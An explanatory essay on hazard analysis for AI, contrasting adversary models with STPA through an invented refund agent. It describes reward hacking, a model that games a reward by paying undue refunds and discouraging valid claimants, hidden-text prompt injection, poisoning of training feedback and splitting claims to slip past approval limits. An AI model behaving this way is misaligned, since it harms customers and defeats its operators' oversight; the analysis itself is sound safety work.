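# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis and adversary models for AI

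## Adversary models, systems-theoretic hazard analysis and learned objectives

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, before any accident, how a system could do harm and what would prevent it. Adversary modelling serves much the same purpose in computer security, but starts with the people who might attack. Researchers now apply both to AI systems, which pose a distinct problem because training can give a model a goal that its developers did not choose. Such a model can do damage even if nobody attacks it and nothing in it breaks. It is still an open question which practice is better suited to that case, and the answer depends largely on what each one directs an analyst to examine.

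An adversary model, often called a threat model, assumes that a system has an attacker and describes what the attacker wants, what they can do, which parts of the system they can reach and how much they know about it. For a bank's website, the attacker might be a thief who wants money, is a skilled programmer, can reach only the public login page and knows nothing of the code behind it. For a language model, it might be someone who hides instructions in a web page that the model will later read. Defenders use the description to decide which defences are worth building. A stronger login page stops the thief but not a bank employee who already has a password to the database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI in a similar way.

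### Accidents in which nothing fails

Systems-theoretic hazard analysis starts with the harm and works back to whatever could allow it, whether or not an attacker is involved. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it to replace an older model of accidents as chains of failures. In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the older model with a tank. Moisture corrodes the tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, the metal gives way under the operating pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. Because each event causes the next, an engineer can prevent the accident by removing one link or putting a barrier between two of them, for example by using thicker metal or building a wall between the tank and the workers.

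The picture also lets analysts calculate the probability of an accident. If, to use invented numbers, a tank has a 1 in 100 chance of serious corrosion over its life, and a corroded tank has a 1 in 50 chance of bursting, then about 1 tank in 5,000 will burst that way. Fault tree analysis, a standard method that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, combines such calculations for a whole plant.

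The sums hold only if each part behaves in the whole as it does alone, the parts don't affect one another through feedback loops, and failures are random enough to have a probability. Leveson and Thomas grant that the electromechanical systems of the past came close enough to meeting these conditions. Software and people do not. A program does what its code dictates every time, even when that is dangerous, and it doesn't wear out as a tank does.

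Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), made the case with an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser, which kept the reaction from overheating. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. It did this when the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had already entered the reactor and the program had only just begun to increase the water flow, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

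No component was broken, and every component, including the software, did what its specification required. A backup computer would not have helped, because it would have followed the same rule and also held the water flow fixed. The rule, to change nothing and call a human when in doubt, is reasonable on its own. It became dangerous only because it was applied when a cooling step was half finished.

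Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) says a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. A mistake in the requirements is a design error, which is not a random event that a spare part could make less frequent. One could still say that whoever wrote the rule failed, and the disagreement is partly about the word "failure". But the distinction matters in practice, because an analyst who searches a plant for things that might break will miss the fault rule, which worked perfectly. The book concludes more generally that reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

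Leveson also objects that event chains have no definite starting point. An investigator can always add an earlier event, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator happened to stop. Leveson observes that when the aim is to assign blame, investigators often stop at the first person or thing that seems a suitable target.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson replaces the chain-of-events model of accidents with STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a control problem. To prevent harm, a system must meet certain conditions, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For a chemical reactor, one constraint might be that the cooling must keep pace with the catalyst. An accident happens when the system's controls do not adequately enforce such a constraint.

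The controller that should enforce it may be a program, a person, a management team or a government agency. A controller issues commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is what it believes about the process at that moment. A program's "beliefs" are the values of its variables. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how such a loop goes wrong. The process model may have been false from the start, or may have become false because feedback was missing, mistaken or late. The rule that turns beliefs into commands can also be bad, which is closer to what happened at the reactor.

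Controllers form a hierarchy in which managers control operators, and regulators control the company that employs them both. The control structure is the map of all these loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up. It lets the analyst of the reactor accident look beyond the software and ask who approved the fault rule, what they knew about the timing of the catalyst, and whether it was anyone's job to check. STAMP still includes component failures as one cause among several, so Leveson and Thomas regard the chain of failures as a special case of STAMP. They argue that methods based on STAMP can find everything the older methods find.

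STAMP is a theory of how accidents come about, and an engineer still needs a procedure. The one for use before an accident is STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which has four steps:

1. The analysts settle which losses the stakeholders find unacceptable and which hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to those losses under some worst-case conditions, they must therefore prevent.
2. They draw the control structure.
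3. They go through the commands in it and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context because they are missing, present, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command, or why a safe command would have no effect.

For use after an accident there is a matching method called CAST, Causal Analysis based on System Theory.

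The analyst can complete all of these steps without knowing whether anyone means harm. Leveson wrote in her 2026 paper that STPA can find scenarios with both intentional and unintentional causes, and that it does not distinguish between them. The aim is to block the path to the loss, whoever or whatever might take it. An adversary model, by contrast, starts with an intention.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the theory to AI. They point out that an AI system can be the controlled process in a control loop, as when developers train it and people monitor it, or the controller, as when it makes its own decisions about something else. They also note that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still bring about hazards, which resembles the chemical reactor case. But they state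 that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend. The claim that systems-theoretic methods handle wrongly learned goals therefore needs a separate argument, beyond the fact that people have begun to use STPA on AI.

### How training produces the wrong goal

The comparison with the reactor is weak in one respect. The fatal rule was in the software requirements, where anyone could have read it before the plant started up, but nobody writes down the rules by which a language model answers a customer. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the model produces an answer, a procedure gives it a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose the reward and the training examples, but they can find out what goal the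 resulting model's behaviour serves only by watching the model or examining its internals.

That goal is the learned objective. The term describes what the model's behaviour actually serves, just as a thermostat's behaviour serves a set temperature. It does not imply that the model wants anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways a learned objective can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers intended, and the model learns the stand-in. In an experiment the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were not right more often. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the model learns a different goal because that goal would have earned the same reward in the training examples.

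*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the observation that models commonly exploit flawed rewards to Krakovna and colleagues (2020). Misgeneralization goes back to two 2022 papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues.

ChatGPT provides a harmless example of the wrong reward in a widely used product. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. To train it, OpenAI had used a reward for playful, nerdy style that unintentionally favored mentions of creatures, with no adversary involved. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin"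 or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, and that personality accounted for just 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Yet as creature words became more common in training samples with the personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI suspects that some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, went back into the data for later training and reinforced the habit. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins. This is a company's account of its own models, and outsiders cannot check the figures, but it is detailed and not flattering enough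 to raise suspicion.

A more careful developer can write a reward without such flaws only in a limited sense, according to a result by Skalse and colleagues that *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. A pair of rewards is unhackable if a model can never gain on one of them by a change that makes it worse on the other. If the model may adopt any behaviour, including randomised behaviour, two rewards can form an unhackable pair only when one of them is constant, meaning that it scores everything the same and so teaches the model nothing. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of possible behaviours is restricted. The result does not show that every stand-in reward will lead to trouble in practice, since training may never come across the bad behaviour, but it does mean that the wording of the reward alone can't rule the trouble out.

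In misgeneralization, a model learns the wrong thing from a correct reward. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced it on purpose. They turned 1,266 maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them with a reward for choosing the correct option. They shuffled the options for one group of models and always put the correct answer at A for the other. The second group's reward was still correct, but models could earn it equally well by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

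They then tested both groups on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got about 67% right after ordinary training and chose A about a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A on 99% of questions and got about 26% right, which is close to chance with four options. Several models could still do the maths. They often reached the correct number in their written reasoning but selected A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a mechanical check of the numbers found this on 19% of test questions, while a second language model that judged the reasoning found it on 66%. These figures are too far apart to establish the true rate, but both are far above the rate after ordinary training.

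The experiment used small models and perfectly lopsided training data, which is seldom found in practice. The effect is also not universal, since some larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems under the same reward. But Mishra and colleagues do establish that a model can score perfectly in training with either goal, so a developer who looks only at that score cannot tell which one the model has learned.

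A model can learn the wrong goal even when some training situations distinguish it from the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. Suppose that a fraction ε of the training situations distinguishes the two goals, that every situation is worth the same, and that a model which follows the proxy earns full reward in the rest. Its average reward is then at least (1 − ε) times the maximum. If ε is 0.01, the model earns at least 99% of the maximum with the wrong goal, so ordinary training, which maximises average reward, has little left to improve. The paper proves that such training is vulnerable to misgeneralization when the distinguishing situations are rare enough, and that training to minimise the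 worst shortfall from the best achievable reward is robust.

The boundary between the two ways is not sharp. Mishra and colleagues' reward could also be called misspecified, since it failed to penalise "choose A". The distinction is useful because the repairs differ. A developer has to change a misspecified reward, but if the model has misgeneralised, the developer can keep the reward and must instead change the situations in which the model earns it.

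A model that has learned a bad reward behaves as it was trained to, much as the reactor's software behaved as its requirements specified. A model that has misgeneralized is harder to fit into the engineering notion of failure, because it met the requirement in every situation the developers tried and departed from their intention in one they hadn't. In most of Leveson's software accidents, the program does exactly what its engineers intended, whereas nobody intended the behaviour that a learned objective produces.

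### The refund agent

The following example and its figures are invented. A retailer uses a language-model agent to answer customers' complaints and questions. The agent handles 1,000 tickets a day. It reads each message, writes the reply, and may issue a refund of up to $100 without human approval. If every ticket led to one refund at the limit, the agent could pay out $100,000 in a day without anyone approving it.

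Every week, or every 7,000 tickets, the retailer retrains the agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for tickets that close and stay closed. This reward looks sensible because customers tend to write again if their problem persists, so a ticket that stays closed usually means the problem is gone. The retailer can also count closed tickets without paying anyone to read them.

But there are other ways to keep a ticket closed. Suppose a customer asks for a $60 refund on an order that doesn't qualify. In such cases, say, a polite and correct refusal leaves the ticket closed 60% of the time, because the other customers come back to argue, while a refund leaves it closed 95% of the time. If a ticket that stays closed is worth 1 and any other ticket 0, the average reward is 0.60 for refusing and 0.95 for refunding. The reward doesn't account for the $60, so training makes undue refunds more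 likely week by week. Training also encourages replies that discourage customers from reopening a ticket, for instance by warning them that a reopened case goes to the back of the queue. These replies cost the retailer nothing at the time. Some of the discouraged customers had valid claims, but because they don't write back, their tickets count as successes and the retailer's weekly figures improve.

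This can happen without any customer lying or any outsider touching the system. The refund agent is mainly a case of the wrong reward, because "closed and stays closed" was not quite what the retailer wanted. But a better reward would not remove the danger. The retailer could start deducting points for every refund that was not due, and judge each one correctly. If nearly all the undue claims in that month's tickets concern electronics, the agent can still earn almost full marks by learning to refuse refunds on electronics, and it will keep paying refunds on shoes whether or not they are due.

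## Writing an adversary model, and what it leaves out when no one attacks

A security team protecting the refund agent would start with the people who might cheat it. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives the team a standard way to describe them. It first separates predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The refund agent is generative. The taxonomy then classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

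The stage is either training or deployment. For many models the two are far apart in time, but the retailer retrains the refund agent every week on that week's tickets, so a message that arrives on Monday is both a request to the current model and a training example for the next one.

Attackers have four possible goals. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system, for instance with a message that sends the agent into an endless task. An attack on integrity makes the system do its job badly in a way that suits the attacker. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, such as another customer's address or the agent's own instructions. These three goals come from conventional computer security. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on the system's output, for example by getting the refund agent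 to write a phishing email.

Capabilities describe what the attacker can control. An attacker with training data control can insert or alter some of the examples from which the model learns. Query access lets an attacker send the model messages and read its replies. Resource control lets them change a document or web page that the model will read, and model control lets them change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box (little or nothing about how the system works) through gray-box to white-box (everything about it). Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders assume it when testing a system against the worst case.

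### Two attackers on the refund agent

Suppose a customer wants $90 back for a jacket that is long past its return date. The customer writes an ordinary complaint and adds a line below it, in white text on a white background, saying that a manager has already approved the refund. This can work on a language model because it receives its instructions and the material it has to process through the same channel, so it has no sure way to distinguish the retailer's instructions from the customer's text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

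This is a deployment-stage attack on integrity that requires only query access. It is a direct prompt injection because the attacker is the system's own user. If an outsider planted the same line in a product page that the agent looks up, the attack would be an indirect prompt injection. The outsider would need resource control, and the retailer would have to screen product pages as well as messages.

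The customer starts with black-box knowledge but may learn more. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of red teaming, in which the company's own specialists attacked AI agents to find weaknesses. Many of their most damaging attacks depended on details of how an agent was built, and the red team often got these details just by asking the agent. A customer who learns of the refund agent's $100 limit can split a $300 claim into three. The red team got past human approval more consistently than any other control, partly through series of small steps, none of which clearly called for review.

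The other attacker is a group that wants the agent to learn a bad habit. Suppose that 100 honest customers a week ask for refunds on a certain pair of headphones without the proof of purchase that the retailer requires. As before, a refused ticket stays closed 60% of the time and a refunded one 95% of the time. The group adds 100 such claims a week, reopening every ticket that the agent refuses and none that it refunds. If the agent treats all the claims alike, the average reward for a refusal falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and the average for a refund rises from 0.95 to 0.975. The advantage of refunding nearly doubles, from 0.35 to 0.675, although the group's tickets make up only about 1.4% of the week's 7,000.

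This is data poisoning, a training-stage attack that requires control over part of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can poison the human feedback a model learns from, because developers may collect it from large numbers of people. The refund agent's feedback comes from anyone who opens a ticket. The group has gray-box knowledge, since it has guessed that closed tickets earn a reward but has not seen the model or the rest of the data. If the group broke into the ticket database and edited the records, much of the work would be conventional hacking, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to older taxonomies of computer security.

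| | Customer with a hidden instruction | Group that manipulates the closing signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Deployment | Training |
| Goal | Integrity: one undue refund | Integrity: a model that refunds a chosen type of claim |
| Capability | Query access | Training data control, then query access to collect |
| Knowledge | Black-box, unless the agent discloses its rules | Gray-box |
| Matching defence | Check each refund against the order record | Limit how many tickets from new or linked accounts enter training |

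The exercise gives the team a manageable list of 96 combinations, made from two stages, four goals, four capabilities and three levels of knowledge. The team can strike out many of them. For example, if nobody outside the retailer can change the model's parameters, the team can rule out the 24 combinations that involve model control for outside attackers. It must then test each remaining combination or accept the risk.

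An adversary model also shows which defences work against which attackers. A filter that finds hidden instructions won't stop the group, whose messages contain none. Cleaning the training data won't stop a customer who wants $90 today. Some attacks need more than one capability. To plant a backdoor in a predictive model, an attacker must insert a trigger into the training examples and later present the same trigger to the finished model, so preventing either step stops the attack.

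None of this proves that a system is safe. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms, unlike much of modern cryptography, have no mathematical proofs of security. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can break them. But a team that works from a finite list of attacks at least knows which ones it has tried.

### An entry with no attacker

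Now suppose that nobody attacks, but the agent has still learned from its reward to grant undue refunds. If it receives 50 undue claims a day for $60 each and pays them all, the retailer loses $3,000 a day. The team can try to enter this case in the same table.

The stage field records when someone mounts an attack, but no one attacked here. The objective formed during the retailer's own routine weekly training. If the team therefore enters "training", the matching defence is to search for tampered examples, and there are none.

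"Integrity" nearly fits as the adversary's goal. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the adversary wants. The refund agent does perform badly, but nobody interfered with it. It pursues the objective the retailer wrote into the reward, so an accurate adversary model would name the retailer as the attacker.

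The capabilities are ways for an outsider to get in, but the agent already has permission to issue refunds. One capability, control over training data, partly fits. The agent has some of this control because its replies affect which tickets stay closed, and those tickets train next week's model. The defence that worked against the group would not help here, because all the accounts belong to genuine customers who behaved normally.

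The knowledge field fits worst. The team could write "white-box", because the objective is in the model's own parameters, or "black-box", because the agent cannot read those parameters, but no defence depends on which they choose. The customer's knowledge mattered because someone who knows about the $100 limit can split a claim to stay under it.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not cover this case, because it excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Its index entry "Misaligned Outputs" refers to cases in which an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make a system's output serve the attacker's ends. It does not describe the refund agent's problem, though the name could suggest that it does.

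A learned objective can also distort the results of the team's tests for attacks. Suppose the team sends the agent 100 undue claims that contain hidden instructions, and the agent pays 90 of them. The attack's apparent success rate is 90%, but if the agent would have paid 88 of the same claims without the instructions, the attack added only two refunds, and a perfect filter for hidden text would prevent only two. The team would discover this only by sending the same claims without the instructions, which someone who thinks only of attackers might not do.

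### Adding a category for rogue agents

The easiest repair is to add the case with no attacker to the list of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, publishes top-ten lists of security risks that software teams often use as checklists. In December 2025 it released one for AI agents, and the tenth entry, ASI10, is Rogue Agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". They distinguish this from ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, which they illustrate with hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data.

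The boundary between the two entries is less clear than their names suggest. According to *OWASP ASI10*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, a prompt injection or a hijacked goal can start an agent's drift, and ASI10 concerns how the agent acts after that. On this reading, the category covers behaviour whatever its cause, so it includes both attacked and unattacked agents. Other short descriptions differ on whether the refund agent would be included. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to "compromised or misaligned agents", which would include it. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals, which would exclude the refund agent because it is neither compromised nor malicious.

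Some published examples do resemble the refund agent. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a blog post from another security vendor, mentions approval agents that silently approve unsafe actions and cost optimizers that delete backups. An agent that deletes backups to cut costs does what its target rewards, much as the refund agent does when it closes tickets by paying people.

The new category does make someone responsible for asking about such behaviour, and a team that works through the list will at least consider it at the tenth entry. Defining the category by behaviour also helps detection, since the team can raise the alarm before it knows the cause. But the refund agent fits the idea of drift poorly. Drift implies that a system starts out sound and then diverges, while each week's training brought this agent closer to what the retailer had asked for.

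Aikido lists strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches as remedies. A sandbox, which confines a program to a closed environment, would not stop the refunds, because the agent has permission to issue them. A kill switch works only after someone has noticed the problem. Monitoring could help, but it would need a method for working out which refunds were due, and the category does not provide one. The category also groups agents under attack, which need better defences, with the refund agent, which needs a different reward.

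### Separating intentional from unintentional failures

An older approach lists accidents separately from attacks. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint work of Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, divides failures into intentional ones, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones, in which a system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". Leveson's chemical reactor would fit that last description well.

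"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. One of the intentional failures is poisoning. In the paper's example, researchers corrupted 8% of the data behind a system for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The first unintentional failure is reward hacking, the paper's term for what a misspecified reward leads to. This is the refund agent's main fault, and it involves no attacker.

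Siva Kumar and colleagues also include a category that roughly fits the agent that refuses undue refunds on electronics but pays them on shoes. They call it "distributional shifts", in which a system meets conditions unlike those it was tested in. Their example is a pair of agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulated world and failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. The category is wider than misgeneralization because it covers an agent that gets lost in new surroundings as well as one that competently pursues the wrong goal there, but it would still lead an analyst to ask how the refund agent handles shoes.

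So the 2019 division names the problem better than the attack taxonomy does, but it gives an analyst much less help in investigating it. For each intentional failure, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether the attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker must know, and whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access. For the six unintentional failures, they record only the type of compromise, and the entry is always "Safety of the system". An analyst can learn from the list that reward hacking exists, but not how to find out where in the refund agent it might happen or what harm it would do.

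Dividing failures by intention also requires the analyst to know the cause before choosing a list. Suppose undue refunds on headphones rise sharply. The group may have poisoned the closing signal, or honest customers may have reopened their tickets because they were annoyed. The two look much alike in the retailer's records, since both show people writing back after a refusal. The causes can also combine. If people hear that the agent pays almost anyone, they will exploit a weakness that no attacker created.

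In 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations codified security failures in AI systems as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became MITRE ATLAS. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recounts this history and presents the company's next taxonomy as a continuation of that work. By origin, ATLAS belongs with the catalogues of attacks, which the 2019 division separates from reward hacking.

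The new taxonomy no longer divides failures by intention. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, distinguishes security failures, which damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. These categories don't require guessing at anyone's motives. But reward hacking, which was on the 2019 list, is not among the 27 failure modes in the paper's overview, possibly because the paper leaves out problems that agents inherit from the underlying models, unless being part of an agent adds something new.

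The white paper lists misalignment as an effect of failures, not as a failure mode. Bryan and colleagues use "agent misalignment" for an agent that pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, and say the cause may be an attack or a flaw in the data or model that no attacker caused. The detailed entries contain little about the second cause. They list misalignment among the effects of attacks such as multi-agent jailbreaks, in which several agents together produce a prompt that defeats their safeguards. They do not list it as an effect of any of the four safety failures that Bryan and colleagues consider new to agents.

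One of those four comes fairly close to the refund agent. It covers systems that put their given objective ahead of people's safety or other systems. In the white paper's example, an agent has to add new entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the old ones. The refund agent's problem is different, because the goal of closing tickets would reward undue refunds even if the agent balanced it perfectly against other concerns. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers an agent that goes beyond what people expect of it, such as one that dismisses an employee when a manager only asked for advice. The refund agent, by contrast, stays within its $100 limit.

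Microsoft published version 2.0 in June 2026, and none of its seven additions covers learned objectives. Six are ways to manipulate or impersonate agents or abuse their tools, and the seventh, disclosure of an agent's inner workings, matters chiefly because it helps attackers. One addition is called "goal hijacking", but it requires adversarial instructions. Microsoft based the revision on a year of red teaming, which mostly finds attacks, so the omission of learned objectives is weak evidence about how often they cause harm.

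### Treating the model as an insider

The retailer can also keep the adversary model unchanged and treat the agent as the attacker. Security teams already plan for insiders, such as a bank employee with a database password, and Palo Alto Networks describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats". The retailer can now fill in the fields that made no sense before. The attack happens at deployment, and its goal is to pay out as much as possible. The agent can read every message, write replies and issue refunds of up to $100. It has access to its instructions and the contents of the tickets.

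There is a good argument for doing this, whether or not the agent wants anything. The loss from any one way of behaving cannot exceed the loss from the worst way. If the retailer's controls cap the worst possible loss, the cap holds for every objective that training might have produced, including those nobody has thought of. The retailer has to know what the agent can do, but it doesn't have to work out what the agent has learned, which is much harder.

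Vassilev and colleagues recommend that designers treat models as untrusted components and build systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. They recommend this because the available defences against prompt injection are unreliable, so their assumption still depends on an outside attacker. Under the insider assumption, designers plan for malicious output from the model even when every customer is honest.

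Assuming the refund agent is hostile leads to concrete defences. At worst, the agent could pay out $100,000 a day. A separate program that stops all automatic refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000 cuts this by 95%, whatever the agent has learned. The assumption also exposes a weakness in human approval. If the agent writes the summary that the approver reads, a hostile agent could make an undue refund look routine. Microsoft advises designers to generate such summaries from the action the agent is about to take instead of from the agent's description. This helps whether the agent is under an attacker's control or has merely learned that persuasive summaries get approved.

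But a limit on the worst case can still allow a smaller loss. The 50 undue refunds of $60 cost $3,000 a day, which is below the $5,000 limit, so the retailer would lose about $1.1 million a year even with the control working as intended. The limit also wouldn't change the reward, so each week's training would keep favouring undue refunds.

Stricter controls could stop the loss, but they would delay more proper refunds or add work. If customers are also owed $4,000 a day in proper refunds, the agent will reach the limit before the day ends and some of them will have to wait. Lowering the limit would make more of them wait. The retailer could have a person check every refund, which would catch the undue ones. But if the agent issues 120 refunds a day and each check takes five minutes, the checks would take ten hours a day, and the retailer bought the agent to save work. That may be too much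 for refunds, but it would be easily justified for an agent that could release a dangerous chemical.

The invented motive can also mislead the team. An insider who wants the retailer's money would never talk a customer out of a refund, so a team that imagines a thief will guard the payments and ignore the replies. Yet some of those replies discourage customers with valid claims. The retailer pays nothing, no limit is reached, and the customers go without money they are owed. The team could instead imagine an insider who wants to cheat customers, but only if it had already recognised an unpaid valid claim as a loss worth preventing.

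## From losses to unsafe control actions

STPA starts with the losses, so the refund team has to decide what it wants to prevent before anyone suggests who or what might cause it. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to identify the people with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The retailer values its money. Its customers value the refunds it owes them and the privacy of their orders and addresses. That gives three losses:

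- L-1: The retailer pays out money that it does not owe.
- L-2: Customers go without money that the retailer owes them.
- L-3: Customers' personal data reaches people who have no right to it.

A team that looks for thieves would miss the second loss. STPA doesn't force the retailer to include it either, and the retailer has some reason not to, because every unpaid claim improves its accounts. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA to AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They accept that no method can compel an analyst to be exhaustive. But if the analysts write down the losses first, a colleague or regulator can see that one is missing and object.

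Rismani and colleagues also found that AI systems can cause losses well beyond death, injury and property damage. For image generators that artists use to make storyboards, their list includes loss of creativity and loss of diversity. These losses are harder to work with than the retailer's, because people will disagree about when a set of pictures has become less diverse, while the retailer can usually settle whether a refund is due by reading its refund policy.

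### Hazards and constraints

The next step is to identify the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to these losses. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can control. They treat the wind that carries the material towards a town as a worst-case condition because engineers can't control it. An analyst therefore has to define the system's boundary, and the most useful boundary includes whatever the designers have some control over. For the refund agent, the model, the payment and ticket software, the training process and the staff who run them make up the refund system, while the customers are outside it.

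| Hazard | Worst-case conditions | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The refund system sends out a refund that is not due [L-1] | The customer keeps the money | SC-1: The refund system must send out only refunds that are due |
| H-2: The refund system leaves a valid claim unpaid for more than 14 days [L-2] | The customer gives up | SC-2: The refund system must pay every valid claim within 14 days |
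| H-3: The refund system puts a customer's data where someone with no right to it can read it [L-3] | Someone reads it | SC-3: The refund system must keep each customer's data away from anyone with no right to it |

Each hazard statement specifies the system, the unsafe condition and the loss it leads to. Negating that condition gives the constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI and derives its constraints in the same way, with two levels of constraints from a single hazard.

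The worst-case conditions include a customer with a valid claim who believes the warning about the back of the queue and does not write again. A more persistent customer would write again and might get paid, so the agent's refusal would do no lasting harm. The hazard is the same in both cases, and the analyst does not have to estimate how many customers are persistent.

A second kind of constraint specifies what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. The retailer could write SC-4: if the refund system sends out an undue refund, the retailer must find out within a day and prevent more like it. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage. A constraint such as "The retailer must install a fraud filter" would commit the team to one remedy before it knows the causes, and a fraud filter would not stop an agent from overpaying honest customers.

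One common error in writing hazards is to include a cause, such as "the agent has learned the wrong objective". Unlike H-1, this wording would lead the team to overlook undue refunds with other causes, such as an employee typing an extra zero into the refund limit. Another error is circular wording, such as "the agent behaves unsafely", which doesn't specify the behaviour to prevent. "The agent issues refunds" is also a poor hazard, because the system has to issue refunds to do its job. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about an aircraft in flight, which could crash but is not in a state that engineers want to prevent.

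Published analyses make these mistakes too. The guide that accompanies PHASE works through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One hazard it lists is that the judge misuses the system. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is a cause, not a hazard, because it describes what one person inside the system did wrong. A system-level hazard might be that a court bases a sentence on a false prediction. Misuse by the judge, bad data, or a badly designed screen could all lead to that.

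### The model as controller and controlled process

The second step is to draw the control structure, with whoever has the most authority at the top. Information that is neither a command nor feedback, such as a file that one team passes to another, runs sideways. The drawing shows who can give commands to whom, not whether anyone obeys them or how the computers are connected.

An AI model has no fixed place in this drawing. Rismani and colleagues studied a system under development in the Netherlands that warns physicians when a premature baby may be getting late-onset sepsis. If physicians are free to ignore the warning, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital makes them follow it, the warning system moves above them and its alarm becomes a command. Even if the software and its error rate are identical in both hospitals, physicians have much less chance to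 correct a false alarm when they must follow it.

The refund agent is both a controller and a controlled process. It controls payments and tickets by deciding which claims to pay and when a ticket is finished, while the operations team limits what it can pay and can switch it off. Having both roles is common in engineering. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, the automation takes commands from the crew and sends its own to the aircraft's physical systems.

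The analysis needs to include both of the agent's roles. If the team drew the agent only as a controlled process, it would not examine the "issue refund" command, and it would study its own staff while ignoring the decisions that cost money. If it drew the agent only as a controller, the diagram would show nobody above the agent who could change its behavior.

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
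|---|---|---|---|
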